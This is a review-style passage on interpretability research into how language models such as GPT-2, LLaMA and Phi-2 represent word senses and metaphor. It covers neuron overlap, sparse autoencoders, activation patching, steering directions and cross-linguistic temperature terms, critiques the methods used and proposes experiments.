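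The lexical contribution ratio compares this difference with the full range of overlap:

R = (O_word − O_sense) / (O_both − O_neither).

In LLaMA-2-70B, the average overlap was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. The ratio was 0.45, so the full range must be about

(0.117 − 0.076) / 0.45 ≈ 0.09.

A ratio of 0.45 does not mean that the word form accounts for 45% of the range. Let F be the average increase in overlap from sharing a word, and M the average increase from sharing a sense. Then F + M is the full range and F − M is the numerator of the ratio, so

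R = (F − M) / (F + M), and the word's share is F / (F + M) = (1 + R) / 2.

This share is about 73% for LLaMA-2-70B, which leaves 27% for the sense. A ratio of zero would mean that the two contribute equally. The next table gives the ratio for five of the models and the share calculated from it.

| Model | Ratio, first layer | Ratio, last layer | Word's share, first layer | Word's share, last layer |
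|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.74 | 0.29 | 87% | 65% |
| BERT Base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 83% | 60% |
| ELECTRA Base | 0.69 | 0.54 | 84% | 77% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 96% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 96% | 63% |

In most models, the sense contributes very little early in the network and more than a third by the end. ELECTRA's ratio, however, fell to 0.25 halfway through the network and then rose again, perhaps because ELECTRA learns by detecting replaced words, a task in which the exact word matters.

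The high ratios in the first layer are not surprising, since every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same vector. Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated the ratio for these starting vectors and got 0.71 for GPT-2. The first layer's ratio is slightly higher, which they take as a sign that the network amplifies the influence of the word form. However, the difference is only 0.02 in GPT-2, and the ratio falls to 0.63 by the second layer. Overall, the layers reduce the influence of the word form.

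Errors in the sense labels could inflate the ratio. GPT-5.5 changed 21% of SemCor's labels when it relabelled the corpus for the lexEN study, so some pairs labelled as different senses may share one. WordNet's synonyms also rarely match exactly in meaning, which would lower O_sense. But label errors in SemCor can't be the main cause of the high ratio, because Ait Hou and Hwa found even higher ratios when they repeated the comparison with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last.

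They also tried to remove the influence of the word form by deleting 20 directions from the space of activations. In GPT-2, the gap between O_word and O_sense shrank from 0.119 to 0.047. Yet the same table lists a rise of 0.019 in O_word and a fall of 0.054 in O_sense, which would widen the gap. The signs of these changes are probably reversed, but until someone checks this, the deletion's effect is unclear.

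### Neurons that separate the senses

The overlap covers all the neurons in a layer, so it could hide a few that respond very differently to the two senses. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa compared every neuron's average activation in sentences with sense A and in sentences with sense B:

d = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ,

where σ is the typical variation within a sense. They call a neuron sense-selective if d is above 2, and sense-blind if d is below 0.5 and the neuron is more active than most. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective for a typical word, or about 22 to 27 out of 3,072.

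Some of these may be chance findings, since the researchers had only 5 to 15 sentences per sense. If activations are normally distributed, a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the sense will have a d above 2 about 1.3% of the time with five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03% with ten. The average was ten, so the problem mainly affects words with few sentences.

A probe identified a word's sense with 91.1% accuracy when it used only the sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with randomly chosen neurons, and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. The word the model was processing could be identified from each of the three groups about 85% of the time. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sense-blind neurons represent the word's form but not its sense.

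The 41.9% score is below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common senses, possibly because of how the researchers tested the probe. They trained it on all but one of a word's sentences, then tested it on the one left out. Suppose a neuron's average activation is the same for both senses. Leaving out a sentence with an unusually high activation for sense A lowers the average of the remaining sense-A sentences, so the left-out sentence looks more like sense B. Choosing neurons with nearly equal averages using the same sentences would therefore push the score below 50%, and choosing neurons with very different averages would inflate the 91.1%. The score for random neurons doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that information about the sense is spread fairly widely.

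A second test supports that reading. On the Wikipedia sentences, classifiers scored 89.8% using GPT-2's most selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% using all its neurons, and still 83.6% using the sense-blind ones. Evidently, a group of neurons can carry considerable information about a word's sense even when each one carries very little.

Ablation can show whether a model uses the information. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons in GPT-2 with their average values, only at the ambiguous word, and measured the change in perplexity for each of its two senses. They repeated this for 53 words. Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes in perplexity.

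| Neurons switched off | Specificity | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Averaged over the two senses, selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ones. Random neurons are a fairer comparison, and their specificity was 0.32, higher than that of the sense-blind neurons. Most of the effect comes from sense B. For sense A, selective neurons were only about twice as specific as random ones, and switching off random neurons changed the perplexity of sense-A sentences slightly more than switching off selective ones did (−0.64 against +0.55). The paper gives no margins of error, so the result for sense A could be noise.

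Another measurement is closer to ordinary prediction. For each sense of "bank", the researchers chose diagnostic words, such as "loan" and "account" for the financial sense and "river" and "shore" for the riverside sense. GPT-2 gave higher probabilities to the words for the right sense in 73% of cases. Switching off selective neurons lowered this by 8 points, and switching off sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. GPT-2's predictions therefore depend on the selective neurons, though these may be following the topic of the sentence rather than the sense of the word. If so, switching them off should affect "loan" similarly when "office" replaces "bank".

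Word form explains only part of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that the score had flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged. They consider this estimate conservative because the correction covered only the 50 neurons that responded most reliably to each word.

### Sparse autoencoders and blended senses

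If single neurons mix concepts, researchers can try to split the activity into cleaner parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained for this purpose. It approximates a vector of activity x as a sum of features,

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i · d_i,

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the fixed direction of feature i, and f_i, which is never negative, measures how active that feature is. Training minimises

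‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i.

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of x. The second penalises activity in the features, so only a few are active at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. There are many more features than numbers in x, in the hope that each will represent a single concept.

Ait Hou and Hwa examined existing autoencoders for GPT-2 and for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. The percentages were similar in a GPT-2 autoencoder with four times as many features. At layer 8, the smaller GPT-2 autoencoder had about 19 active features per word, and fewer than three were sense-blind.

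A feature that responds to both senses of "bank" is not necessarily a failure, because it may consistently represent the word form. This explanation does not fit Feature 5132, one of the paper's main examples, which responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. The researchers say it encodes word form, but a feature that is active for so many words can't identify any one of them. It may represent something much more general.

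Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, designed a test for these features using 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context task. In half of the pairs, a word has the same meaning in both sentences, as in an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half, the word's meaning differs, as in the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between teeth. For each sentence, they identified the most active feature at the word. Ideally, the two sentences should share this feature only when the word has the same meaning in both.

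In tests mostly on GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose with the number of features but levelled off at roughly 49,000, about 64 times the size of the hidden state. This fits Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that even larger autoencoders still blend senses. Newer types of autoencoder, designed to copy the network's activity more accurately with fewer active features, separated meanings no better than the basic type.

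Minegishi and colleagues also conclude that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish meanings, because the most active feature differed more often for pairs with different meanings. This is weak evidence, because features that responded at random would differ for almost every pair, including those with the same meaning. The researchers warn against relying on this measure alone. A combined measure that also counts pairs with the same meaning was lower for attention than for other parts of the layer, so attention's features may simply be less consistent.

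To see what a feature represents, they applied the logit lens to it and listed the tokens it made most likely. For "space", the top tokens were "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for the feature from the astronaut sentence, and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for the one from the sentence about teeth. But for "ball", the top tokens for the feature from a sentence about a formal dance were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". This feature seems to continue the spelling of the word, and none of the tokens clearly relates to dancing.

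A different training method can separate some blended senses. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature that covered both "it was too hot" and "me too". When training also penalised features that other features could reconstruct, the autoencoder learned separate features for excess and for "too" at the end of a sentence. These uses differ in grammar and position as well as meaning, so they are easier to separate than the two senses of "bank".

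Several studies question whether neurons need splitting. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model have a single role or one role far more important than the others. A role can combine form and meaning. Cammarata (2026) describes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither letter sequence.

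It also matters whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, took the second approach and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both when the next word should begin the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and when it should name the evangelist. The two names refer to unrelated things, but the neuron contributes the same word form in both cases.

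### Overlap at the word and predictions after it

Ait Hou and Hwa measured activity at the ambiguous word itself, where the word form is the model's latest input. Even a model that follows the sense perfectly needs to represent that form, for example to repeat the word later or apply the right grammar. Large overlap between senses at that point therefore does not show that the model's later predictions ignore the sense.

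For example, in a hypothetical model with four neurons, the first responds to the word "bank", the second to any other word, the third to finance and the fourth to riversides.

| Word in context | "bank" | Other word | Finance | Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank (financial) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bank (riverside) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lender | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| shore | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine similarity is 0.9 between the two uses of "bank", 0.1 between the financial "bank" and "lender", and 0 between the financial "bank" and "shore". Two financial uses of "bank" have a similarity of 1. The lexical contribution ratio is therefore

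R = (0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0) = 0.8.

Now suppose that only "loan" or "boat" can come next. The score for "loan" is five times the activation of the finance neuron, and the score for "boat" is five times that of the riverside neuron. The probability of "loan" is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 0.993

after the financial "bank" and 0.007 after the riverside one. This model has a higher ratio than any layer of GPT-2 had on the SemCor sentences, yet its predictions depend entirely on the sense. The ratio treats large activations as important, but a later layer can give a small activation a large weight. This is also why a high overlap between neurons is compatible with the diverging predictions that Scott and colleagues found in late layers.

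Senses also overlap in left-to-right models because SemCor's sentences come from ordinary texts, where the words that settle the sense often come after the target word. Results for "must" show how much earlier context can matter. Başar and colleagues took sentences from conversations between mothers and young children and tested the models with and without up to five earlier remarks by the adult. With the earlier remarks, accuracy rose from 42% to 73% for GPT-2 and from 60% to 78% for Pythia. The accuracy of the masked model RoBERTa, which could already use the rest of the sentence, rose only from 86% to 94%. The remarks were whatever the adult had said before, and some probably gave no clue to the sense.

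Repeating a sentence gives a left-to-right model the whole sentence before it processes the second copy. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, gave models each text twice and took the tokens' vectors from the second copy, which can contain information about words that come later in the text. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that repetition also helps with tasks that label each token, and that further repetitions help more. Running the four-way comparison at the second "bank" would show how much of the overlap comes from clues that follow the word. As in Capone and colleagues' study, copying could distort the results for the last layers.

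Researchers could use ablation to test whether the model uses the sense-selective neurons to track the sense of "bank". They would switch off those neurons at the noun in all four versions ("local" or "steep" with "bank" or the control word "road") and measure the difference of differences, D(manager), again. If the model uses those neurons to predict from the sense of "bank", D(manager) should shrink towards zero, and switching off the same number of random neurons should have much less effect.

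## Literal and metaphorical adjectives inside the network

The two senses of "bank" are unrelated, so a network has to learn them one at a time. Metaphorical senses follow more general patterns, and a network could represent them in two ways. It could have a general component for metaphor, which separates "a cold reply" from "cold soup" and also "a sharp comment" from "a sharp knife". Or it could have separate mappings, such as one from temperature to friendliness and another from sharpness to tone of voice. If h is the hidden state, the two possibilities are roughly

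general: h(metaphorical) ≈ h(literal) + g, with the same g for every adjective;

separate: h(metaphorical) ≈ h(literal) + v, with a different v for each mapping.

A general component would not be enough to predict the next word. A reader who knows only that "bright" is metaphorical in "a bright child" does not yet know that it means "clever", so later layers would have to combine g with information about the adjective. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which kind of representation language models have.

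The idea of separate mappings comes from conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that people understand one area of experience, the source domain, in terms of another, the target domain. "Half-baked idea" and "food for thought", for example, both treat ideas as food. In 2016, Gutiérrez, Shutova and colleagues, in *Literal and Metaphorical Senses in Compositional Distributional Semantic Models*, tested this idea with vectors calculated from how often words occur near each other. They represented an adjective as a matrix A that turns the vector n of a noun into a vector for the whole phrase. For each source domain, they fitted another matrix C that turns literal phrases into metaphorical ones:

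A_met · n ≈ C · A_lit · n.

They fitted C without one of the domain's adjectives, then used it to predict that adjective's metaphorical uses. For example, they predicted the metaphorical uses of "warm" with a mapping learned from "cold", "heated" and "icy". The predictions improved for 18 of 19 adjectives, and the error fell by 11.5% on average. Adjectives from one source domain therefore share a mapping. The study did not fit a single mapping for all domains, so it does not show whether the domains also have something in common.

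### A subspace that changes the label

In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) looked for a general representation of metaphor in seven language models. They used about 8,600 phrases collected by Gutiérrez and colleagues, with 23 adjectives from eight source domains. "Warm coffee" is labelled literal and "warm welcome" metaphorical, while environmental uses of temperature words have no label of their own. The researchers turned each phrase into a sentence such as "The welcome is warm", gave the model a few labelled examples, and asked it to classify the new sentence as literal or metaphorical. Llama 3.1 8B classified 84% correctly.

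They first used activation patching to find where the network held the information that determined the label. In one test, they copied hidden states between "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". Patching affected the label most at the noun that differed, at the end of the sentence including its full stop, and at the colon just before the model's answer. By the full stop, the model has processed both the noun and the adjective.

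Copying the whole hidden state there also copies information that has nothing to do with metaphor. The researchers therefore searched for a subspace, a small set of directions within the much larger space of hidden states. Let R be a matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. If h is the hidden state and μ is the average hidden state for the other label, the replacement is

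h′ = h − R Rᵀ h + R Rᵀ μ.

The second term removes the part of h in the subspace, and the third adds the corresponding part of μ, leaving the rest of h unchanged. The search adjusted R, but not the model, so that this replacement would flip the model's label from "literal" to "metaphoric" or the reverse.

The replacement, using 16 directions in layer 11, flipped the label as intended for 79.3% of the test examples in Llama 3.1 8B. In the other models, the share ranged from 64.0% to 84.3%.

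The researchers then compared this general subspace with subspaces that were each trained on one domain. The table gives the share of labels flipped. The last two columns come from a control experiment on Gemma 2 9B, in which the general subspace was trained on a smaller sample.

| Source domain | Llama, own subspace | Llama, general | Gemma, own subspace | Gemma, general with smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
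| Clarity | 0.316 | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.513 |
| Depth | 0.343 | 0.910 | 0.227 | 0.855 |
| Light | 0.322 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.412 |
| Strength | 0.606 | 0.967 | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Substance | 0.309 | 0.814 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| Taste | 0.645 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 0.750 |
| Temperature | 0.470 | 0.568 | 0.583 | 0.447 |
| Texture | 0.343 | 0.713 | 0.506 | 0.587 |

In Llama, the general subspace did better in every domain, though only slightly for temperature (0.568 against 0.470). Li and colleagues conclude that they have found a general concept of metaphor.

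The comparison does not show that temperature metaphors lack a representation of their own. The search for a temperature subspace could have found the general subspace, or one close to it, and scored at least as well, so its lower score suggests that it had too few examples to find the best directions.

Li and colleagues ran the control on Gemma for this reason. They limited the general subspace's training sample to match the smallest domain, which had 255 examples. The general subspace still did better in six of the eight domains, though for substance the difference was well within chance. The domain's own subspace was clearly better for light and temperature. It is unclear from the paper whether the general subspace was trained on 255 examples in total or 255 from each domain. If it was 255 in total, larger domains had more data for their own subspaces, which could explain the two exceptions.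 If it was 255 from each, the general subspace still had about eight times as much data as the smallest domain.

The researchers also trained the general subspace on examples from every domain, including the one they tested it on. With 16 directions, it could hold several separate mappings. A stricter test would leave one domain out of the training, as Gutiérrez and colleagues left out one adjective.

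In another experiment in the study, the researchers calculated a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for metaphorical and literal sentences. They derived one from adjectives and another from a separate set of noun metaphors, such as "The book is a puzzle". On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete shift in the label probabilities, the noun direction moved literal adjective sentences towards "metaphoric" by 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the adjective direction moved them by only 0.47. Mappings for particular adjectives would not explain this result, so the model seems to have something general that affects the label.

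### From labels to explanations

Li and colleagues also tested whether the general representation affects more than the label. They gave the models five example explanations, such as "warm" meaning "affectionate and emotionally inviting" in "The welcome was warm". Each model then explained the adjective in a new sentence while the researchers changed the model's hidden state at every generated token. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged whether each explanation described a literal or a metaphorical sense.

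The effect on explanations was much weaker than on labels, even though the researchers multiplied the change by five. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the subspace made 34% of the literal explanations metaphorical and 9% of the metaphorical explanations literal. Adding or subtracting the average difference gave 44% and 3%. At the same strength, the highest rates in any model were 52% and 28%. Explanations that kept repeating a word counted as failures, so the failures include damaged text as well as explanations whose sense didn't change.

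In one successful case, Llama first explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery", then as "extremely cold and unfriendly" after the change. In another, its explanation of "clear" in "clear broth" went from "transparent and free from impurities" to "transparent and easy to understand". The same kind of change produced a different metaphorical sense for each adjective, as one would expect from a general component that later layers combine with the adjective. However, these are selected examples, and the prompt named the adjective and asked for its meaning, so the model may already have been comparing that adjective's senses, as it would in a dictionary task.

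### Reading the difference between two hidden states as words

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, used ordinary continuations without asking for a label or an explanation. The method builds on the logit lens. For many texts, the highest-scoring tokens in the middle layers are common words such as "not" and "more". Tuomi instead subtracts the hidden states of two similar texts and converts the difference:

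Δz = W · (h_A − h_B).

What the two hidden states share cancels out. The highest-scoring tokens in Δz belong to text A, and the lowest-scoring tokens belong to text B.

The main example compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the tokens on the "hot dog" side include "fried", "crispy" and "delicious", and those on the "cold dog" side include "grooming" and "Paw".

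Tuomi copied hidden states from the "cold dog" text into the "hot dog" text to trace how the food meaning reaches the prediction. The table shows how this changed the total probability that the next token was a food word, and what the model's continuation was about.

| Word whose hidden state changed | Layer | Probability of food words | Subject of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 | spicy food |
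| dog | 2 | 0.00 | a panting animal |
| dog | 8 | 0.02 | unclear (something that children like) |
| dog | 20 | 0.13 | spicy food |
| was | 2 | 0.16 | food that costs more than a hamburger |
| was | 12 | 0.06 | food in an oven |
| was | 20 | 0.00 | a shivering animal |

Changing "dog" in an early layer removed the food meaning, but by layer 20 it made little difference. Changing "was" made little difference in early layers but removed the food meaning in later ones. The network therefore forms the meaning of the compound at "dog" and later carries it to "was", where it predicts the next word. The change at "dog" had to reach another word before it could affect the prediction, unlike in Scott and colleagues' late-layer patching of homonyms.

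Part of this route is visible in layers 4 and 5. The feed-forward network in layer 4 adds the food meaning at "dog". In layer 5, one attention head at "was" gives "dog" a weight of 0.91 and passes on information related to cooking and eating. Oh and colleagues similarly found that a model retrieves the figurative meaning of idioms in early layers.

A further test shows that a large, readable part of the difference between two hidden states can be irrelevant to the prediction, so words read from such a difference need checking. Tuomi built three directions from other nouns, one for edible things, one for pets and one for temperature. The difference between the two texts contained all three in similar amounts at layer 20 (+21 for edible, −20 for pet and +15 for hot). Tuomi then moved the "cold dog" hidden state along each direction and measured food words as a share of all food and animal words.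 The edible direction alone raised this share from 0 to 0.03, and the pet direction alone raised it to 0.01. Together they raised it to 0.98. The temperature direction had no effect, alone or in combination.

### Four adjectives and their directions

Tuomi applied the same method to four adjectives. For "cold", one literal text was "The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was". The matching metaphorical text was "The reception at the party was extremely cold. The atmosphere was". Tuomi compared the layer 24 hidden states at the last word.

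| Adjective | End of the literal text | End of the metaphorical text | Words on the metaphorical side |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | The temperature was | The atmosphere was | tense, mood, vibe |
| sharp | The blade was | The tone was | tone, sarcastic, condescending |
| bright | The light was | The child was | proud, gifted, grades |
| heavy | The weight was | The mood was | mood, gloomy, bleak |

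"Cold" and "heavy" led to words about mood, "sharp" to words about tone and "bright" to words about intelligence. The direction for each adjective was fairly stable across four pairs of texts, with cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.88. A direction calculated from three "cold" pairs also worked on the fourth. When Tuomi subtracted it, the predictions moved towards "tense", and adding it moved them towards "below" and "freezing".

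In the most important test, Tuomi added the direction for one adjective to a text about another. If the model had a single direction from metaphorical to literal, adding it to "The room was extremely heavy. The mood was" should make the model continue with words about weight. The unmodified model continued with "somber". With the "cold" direction added at three times its usual size, it continued with "below zero". Adding the "sharp" direction changed the model's description of a cold atmosphere from "chilly, unwelcoming" to "sharp and unwelcoming".

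Tuomi concludes that the model has separate mappings between domains rather than a single feature for figurative language. The similarities between the four directions seem to support this. "Cold" and "heavy" have a cosine similarity of 0.58, while "bright" has similarities of 0.03 to 0.14 with the other three. Suppose each direction is the sum of a general metaphor component, which accounts for a share s of the squared length, and a remainder unrelated to the other directions. The cosine similarity between any two would then be s. The three values for "bright" average about 0.08, so a general component could make up only a small part of that direction.

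But it is doubtful that these directions represent the adjectives. The literal and metaphorical texts also differ in their other words, most obviously in the noun just before "was". A model that ignored "cold" would still predict a number after "The temperature was" and a mood after "The atmosphere was". The direction for "cold" may therefore represent the difference between these two topics. Adding it to a text about a heavy mood would then produce "below zero" for a reason unrelated to metaphor. The similarity between "cold" and "heavy" could also arise because "The atmosphere was" and "The mood was" lead to similar words.

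A control could settle this. If "The ice in the bucket was extremely old. The temperature was" and "The reception at the party was extremely long. The atmosphere was" gave nearly the same direction, the adjective would have contributed little. Tuomi's hot dog experiment is better controlled, because its two texts differ in only one word and the test of the temperature direction shows that heat alone does not produce the food meaning.

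"Heavy" also behaved differently from the other adjectives. Adding its own literal direction to "The mood was" should have produced words about weight, but even at twice the usual size, the model continued with "too dark for the party". The corresponding test worked for "cold" at the usual size and for "sharp" and "bright" at twice that size. Four adjectives in one small model are few to generalise from. Tuomi also selected the paper's examples, all from handmade texts, out of several hundred readings.

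### Why the studies disagree

The models had different tasks in the two studies. Li and colleagues' models had to give every metaphor the same label. To do this, a network must at some point treat "warm welcome" and "sharp tongue" alike, because both lead to the token for "metaphoric". A subspace that controls this token could exist even if the model never grouped the two phrases when it continued a text. Similarly, a model sorting sentences by whether they mention food would need some general representation of food.

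This remains possible even though the subspace lies at the full stop, before the words "This sentence is:", because the model has already seen the task in the labelled examples earlier in the prompt. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the representation may be adapted to classification, which would partly account for its weaker effect on explanations.

Some evidence suggests that metaphors have something in common even without such a prompt. Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022), in *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained probes to recognise metaphors from hidden states. The information they used was mostly in the middle layers, and probes trained on one dataset or language also worked on others. Like other probe results, this does not show that the model uses the information to predict words.

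Changing a subspace provides causal evidence, but that evidence can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a change can activate a dormant pathway, which does not normally affect the output. The model then behaves as if the researchers had changed the feature they were looking for, even though it usually relies on something else. This is a concern for Li and colleagues because they chose directions by how well changing them flipped the label. Tuomi raises the same concern about the edible and pet directions.

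Tuomi's test has the opposite weakness. It compared texts about very different topics, so the differences in topic could have hidden a smaller component common to all metaphors. Such a component could still exist even though the "cold" direction mainly changes the topic to temperature.

### Making ordinary continuations more metaphorical

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a general metaphor direction in four models. They gave the models literal picture captions in six languages and asked them only to continue the sentence, not to label it. They calculated the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for literal captions from the average for metaphorical texts, and added it while the model processed the prompt.

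A direction calculated from one language increased metaphors in another. The share of continuations that a DeepSeek model classified as containing a metaphor rose from 32.2% to 49.4% on average. For example, a direction calculated from German led a model to describe a kitchen in English as "the heart of the home". The direction therefore does not depend on particular English words.

The common part may not be specific to metaphor either. Liu and colleagues tested directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm on English and Chinese prompts. The direction for the intended figure of speech raised that figure's average rate from 16.1% to 25.3%, and the average of the directions for the other figures raised it to 22.8%. For metaphor in Chinese, the average of the other directions worked better than the metaphor direction in three of the four models. The common part may therefore reflect figurative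 language in general, or just a more expressive style than that of picture captions.

In a small follow-up, Liu and colleagues reduced the difference in content by using 50 pairs of English sentences with similar meanings, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". In Qwen3-8B, the resulting direction raised the share of English continuations with metaphors from 30% to 76%. The topic can't explain this increase, although the metaphorical sentences may also be more vivid. But the same model's average gain for metaphor fell from +5.8 to −1.8 points in another check, which used Wikipedia sentences as prompts and replaced the captions with literal examples from the metaphor datasets.

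These experiments make a general component more plausible, but they only measured how often a model writes metaphors. A model could have a general tendency to write figuratively and still use separate mappings to interpret "cold" and "bright" in a particular sentence.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would use ordinary continuations, many adjectives and the same models for both hypotheses. It would also have to separate the adjective from the topic. This is possible if the difference of differences is applied to hidden states instead of probabilities. With "long" as the neutral adjective, the direction for "cold" would be

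v(cold) = ( h(reply, cold) − h(reply, long) ) − ( h(soup, cold) − h(soup, long) ).

Each h comes from the same later word, such as "so" in "The reply was cold, so". As with probabilities, the separate effects of the noun and the adjective cancel. Researchers would repeat this for many nouns and several neutral adjectives.

They would then average the directions from every source domain except temperature to get a candidate for the general component g. Adding g to an ambiguous sentence such as "The reception was cold, so" would test it on a domain not used to calculate it. If g represents metaphor in general, words about unfriendliness should become more likely after "cold". Similarly, if light is the domain left out, words about intelligence should become more likely after "bright". If the model has only separate mappings, g should have little effect or should make words from the other adjectives'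 target domains more likely.

The choice of adjectives matters because a component for emotions or personality could look like one for metaphor. "Sharp" and "bright" can both describe intelligence but come from different source domains, and "sharp" can also describe a tone of voice. Comparing these uses would show whether a direction depends on the source, the target or both. Literal descriptions would be another control. "The reply was unfriendly" has the same target domain as "The reply was cold", so a component that is equally strong in both is not specific to metaphor. Tuomi proposes building a direction for emotion from unrelated texts and adding it to new adjectives. This would test whether metaphors share a target domain, but not whether they share anything else.

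The last step would be to remove g from the hidden states. If g has length one, the calculation is

h′ = h − (g · h) g.

If "cold" still affected the predictions after "soup" and "reply" differently, the model would also have a more specific mapping. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar procedure for true and false statements. The procedure first finds directions that separate them in every domain tested, then removes those directions and finds others that work in particular domains. Models may also represent metaphor in both ways. The general component may be easiest to detect when models label sentences, while the specific mappings may matter more when they predict the next word.

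## Objects, surroundings and people: the senses of "cold"

Studies that sort adjectives into literal and metaphorical put "The soup was cold" and "The morning was cold" in the same group. For example, when Li and colleagues had a second model judge explanations of adjectives, the instructions allowed only two answers and listed temperature among the literal properties. But some languages use different words for a cold object and cold surroundings. A model could perfectly separate "cold soup" from "a cold reply" and still not distinguish cold soup from a cold morning.

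### Temperature by touch, in the surroundings and in the body

Koptjevskaja-Tamm (2022), in *Semantic maps and temperature*, distinguishes three main kinds of temperature. Tactile temperature belongs to things people can touch, as in "The stones are hot". Ambient temperature belongs to surroundings such as weather, rooms and seasons, as in "The summer was hot". Personal-feeling temperature is a bodily sensation, as in "I am hot". English uses the same adjective for all three, but Khanty, a language of Siberia, has one word for cold things and another for cold surroundings and people who feel cold.

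| Kind of temperature | Example, translated | Khanty word for "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Tactile | My cat's nose is cold | *pɔtəm* |
| Ambient | The spring was very cold | *iśk'i* |
| Personal-feeling | I feel cold | *iśk'i* |

Other languages divide the three senses differently. In Palula, spoken in Pakistan, the same adjective describes hot tea and a hot room, but an unrelated noun appears in the sentences for "It was very hot last year" and "We were feeling hot". Koptjevskaja-Tamm suggests that ambient temperature is like the temperature of a stone in that other people can check it, and like a bodily feeling in that it concerns comfort. This is a good reason to treat environmental uses as a separate category.

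Some languages make the distinction only for heat or only for cold. Russian has separate adjectives for hot things and hot weather but only one for cold. Kambaata, spoken in Ethiopia, does the reverse, as Treis and Doyiso (2019) describe in *Issues and maize bread taste good when they're cool*.

Japanese normally uses *tsumetai* for cold things and *samui* for cold surroundings or a person who feels cold, though *tsumetai* sometimes describes mornings and autumns too. Wang, Huang and Zhong, in *A Corpus-Based Cognitive Semantic Analysis of the Polysemy*, examined 3,930 uses of *tsumetai* in written Japanese and found that 57.2% described objects. *Tsumetai* also describes an unfriendly person, look or reply, which is a clue to where the metaphor comes from. Shindō (2015), in *Subdomains of temperature concepts in Japanese*, found that tactile and non-tactile adjectives differ strikingly in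 the nouns they go with and in their metaphorical uses.

These differences in wording would make the task easier for a language model. *There is no thermostat in the forest* points out that Japanese even writes *atatakai* ("warm") with one character for a room and another for an object, although the two words sound the same. A model trained on Japanese can tell these senses apart by their written form, whereas a model trained on English has to use the context.

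### "Bright" and "climate"

"Bright" has a similar range. A lamp is bright because it gives off light, a room is bright because light fills it, and a bright student is clever. Li and colleagues gave their models the example "The lamp was bright", where "bright" means "emitting a strong, clear light". That explanation doesn't fit a bright room, but a judge with only two categories has to call both uses literal.

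"Climate" is not used to describe objects. Its basic sense already concerns surroundings, as in "a dry climate", and the metaphorical use in "the political climate" extends that sense. Environmental uses are therefore not always a middle stage between a literal use and a metaphorical one. "Climate" is also hard to test because the adjective before it usually indicates the topic. After "political", a model can predict words about elections without relying on "climate". A sentence such as "The climate in the capital had changed" allows both readings, so an earlier sentence could determine which one applies.

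### What researchers have measured in language models

A search found no direct comparison of literal, environmental and metaphorical uses of "cold" in a language model. The closest experiment is Tuomi's, which contrasted cold ice in a bucket with a cold reception at a party but included no environmental use.

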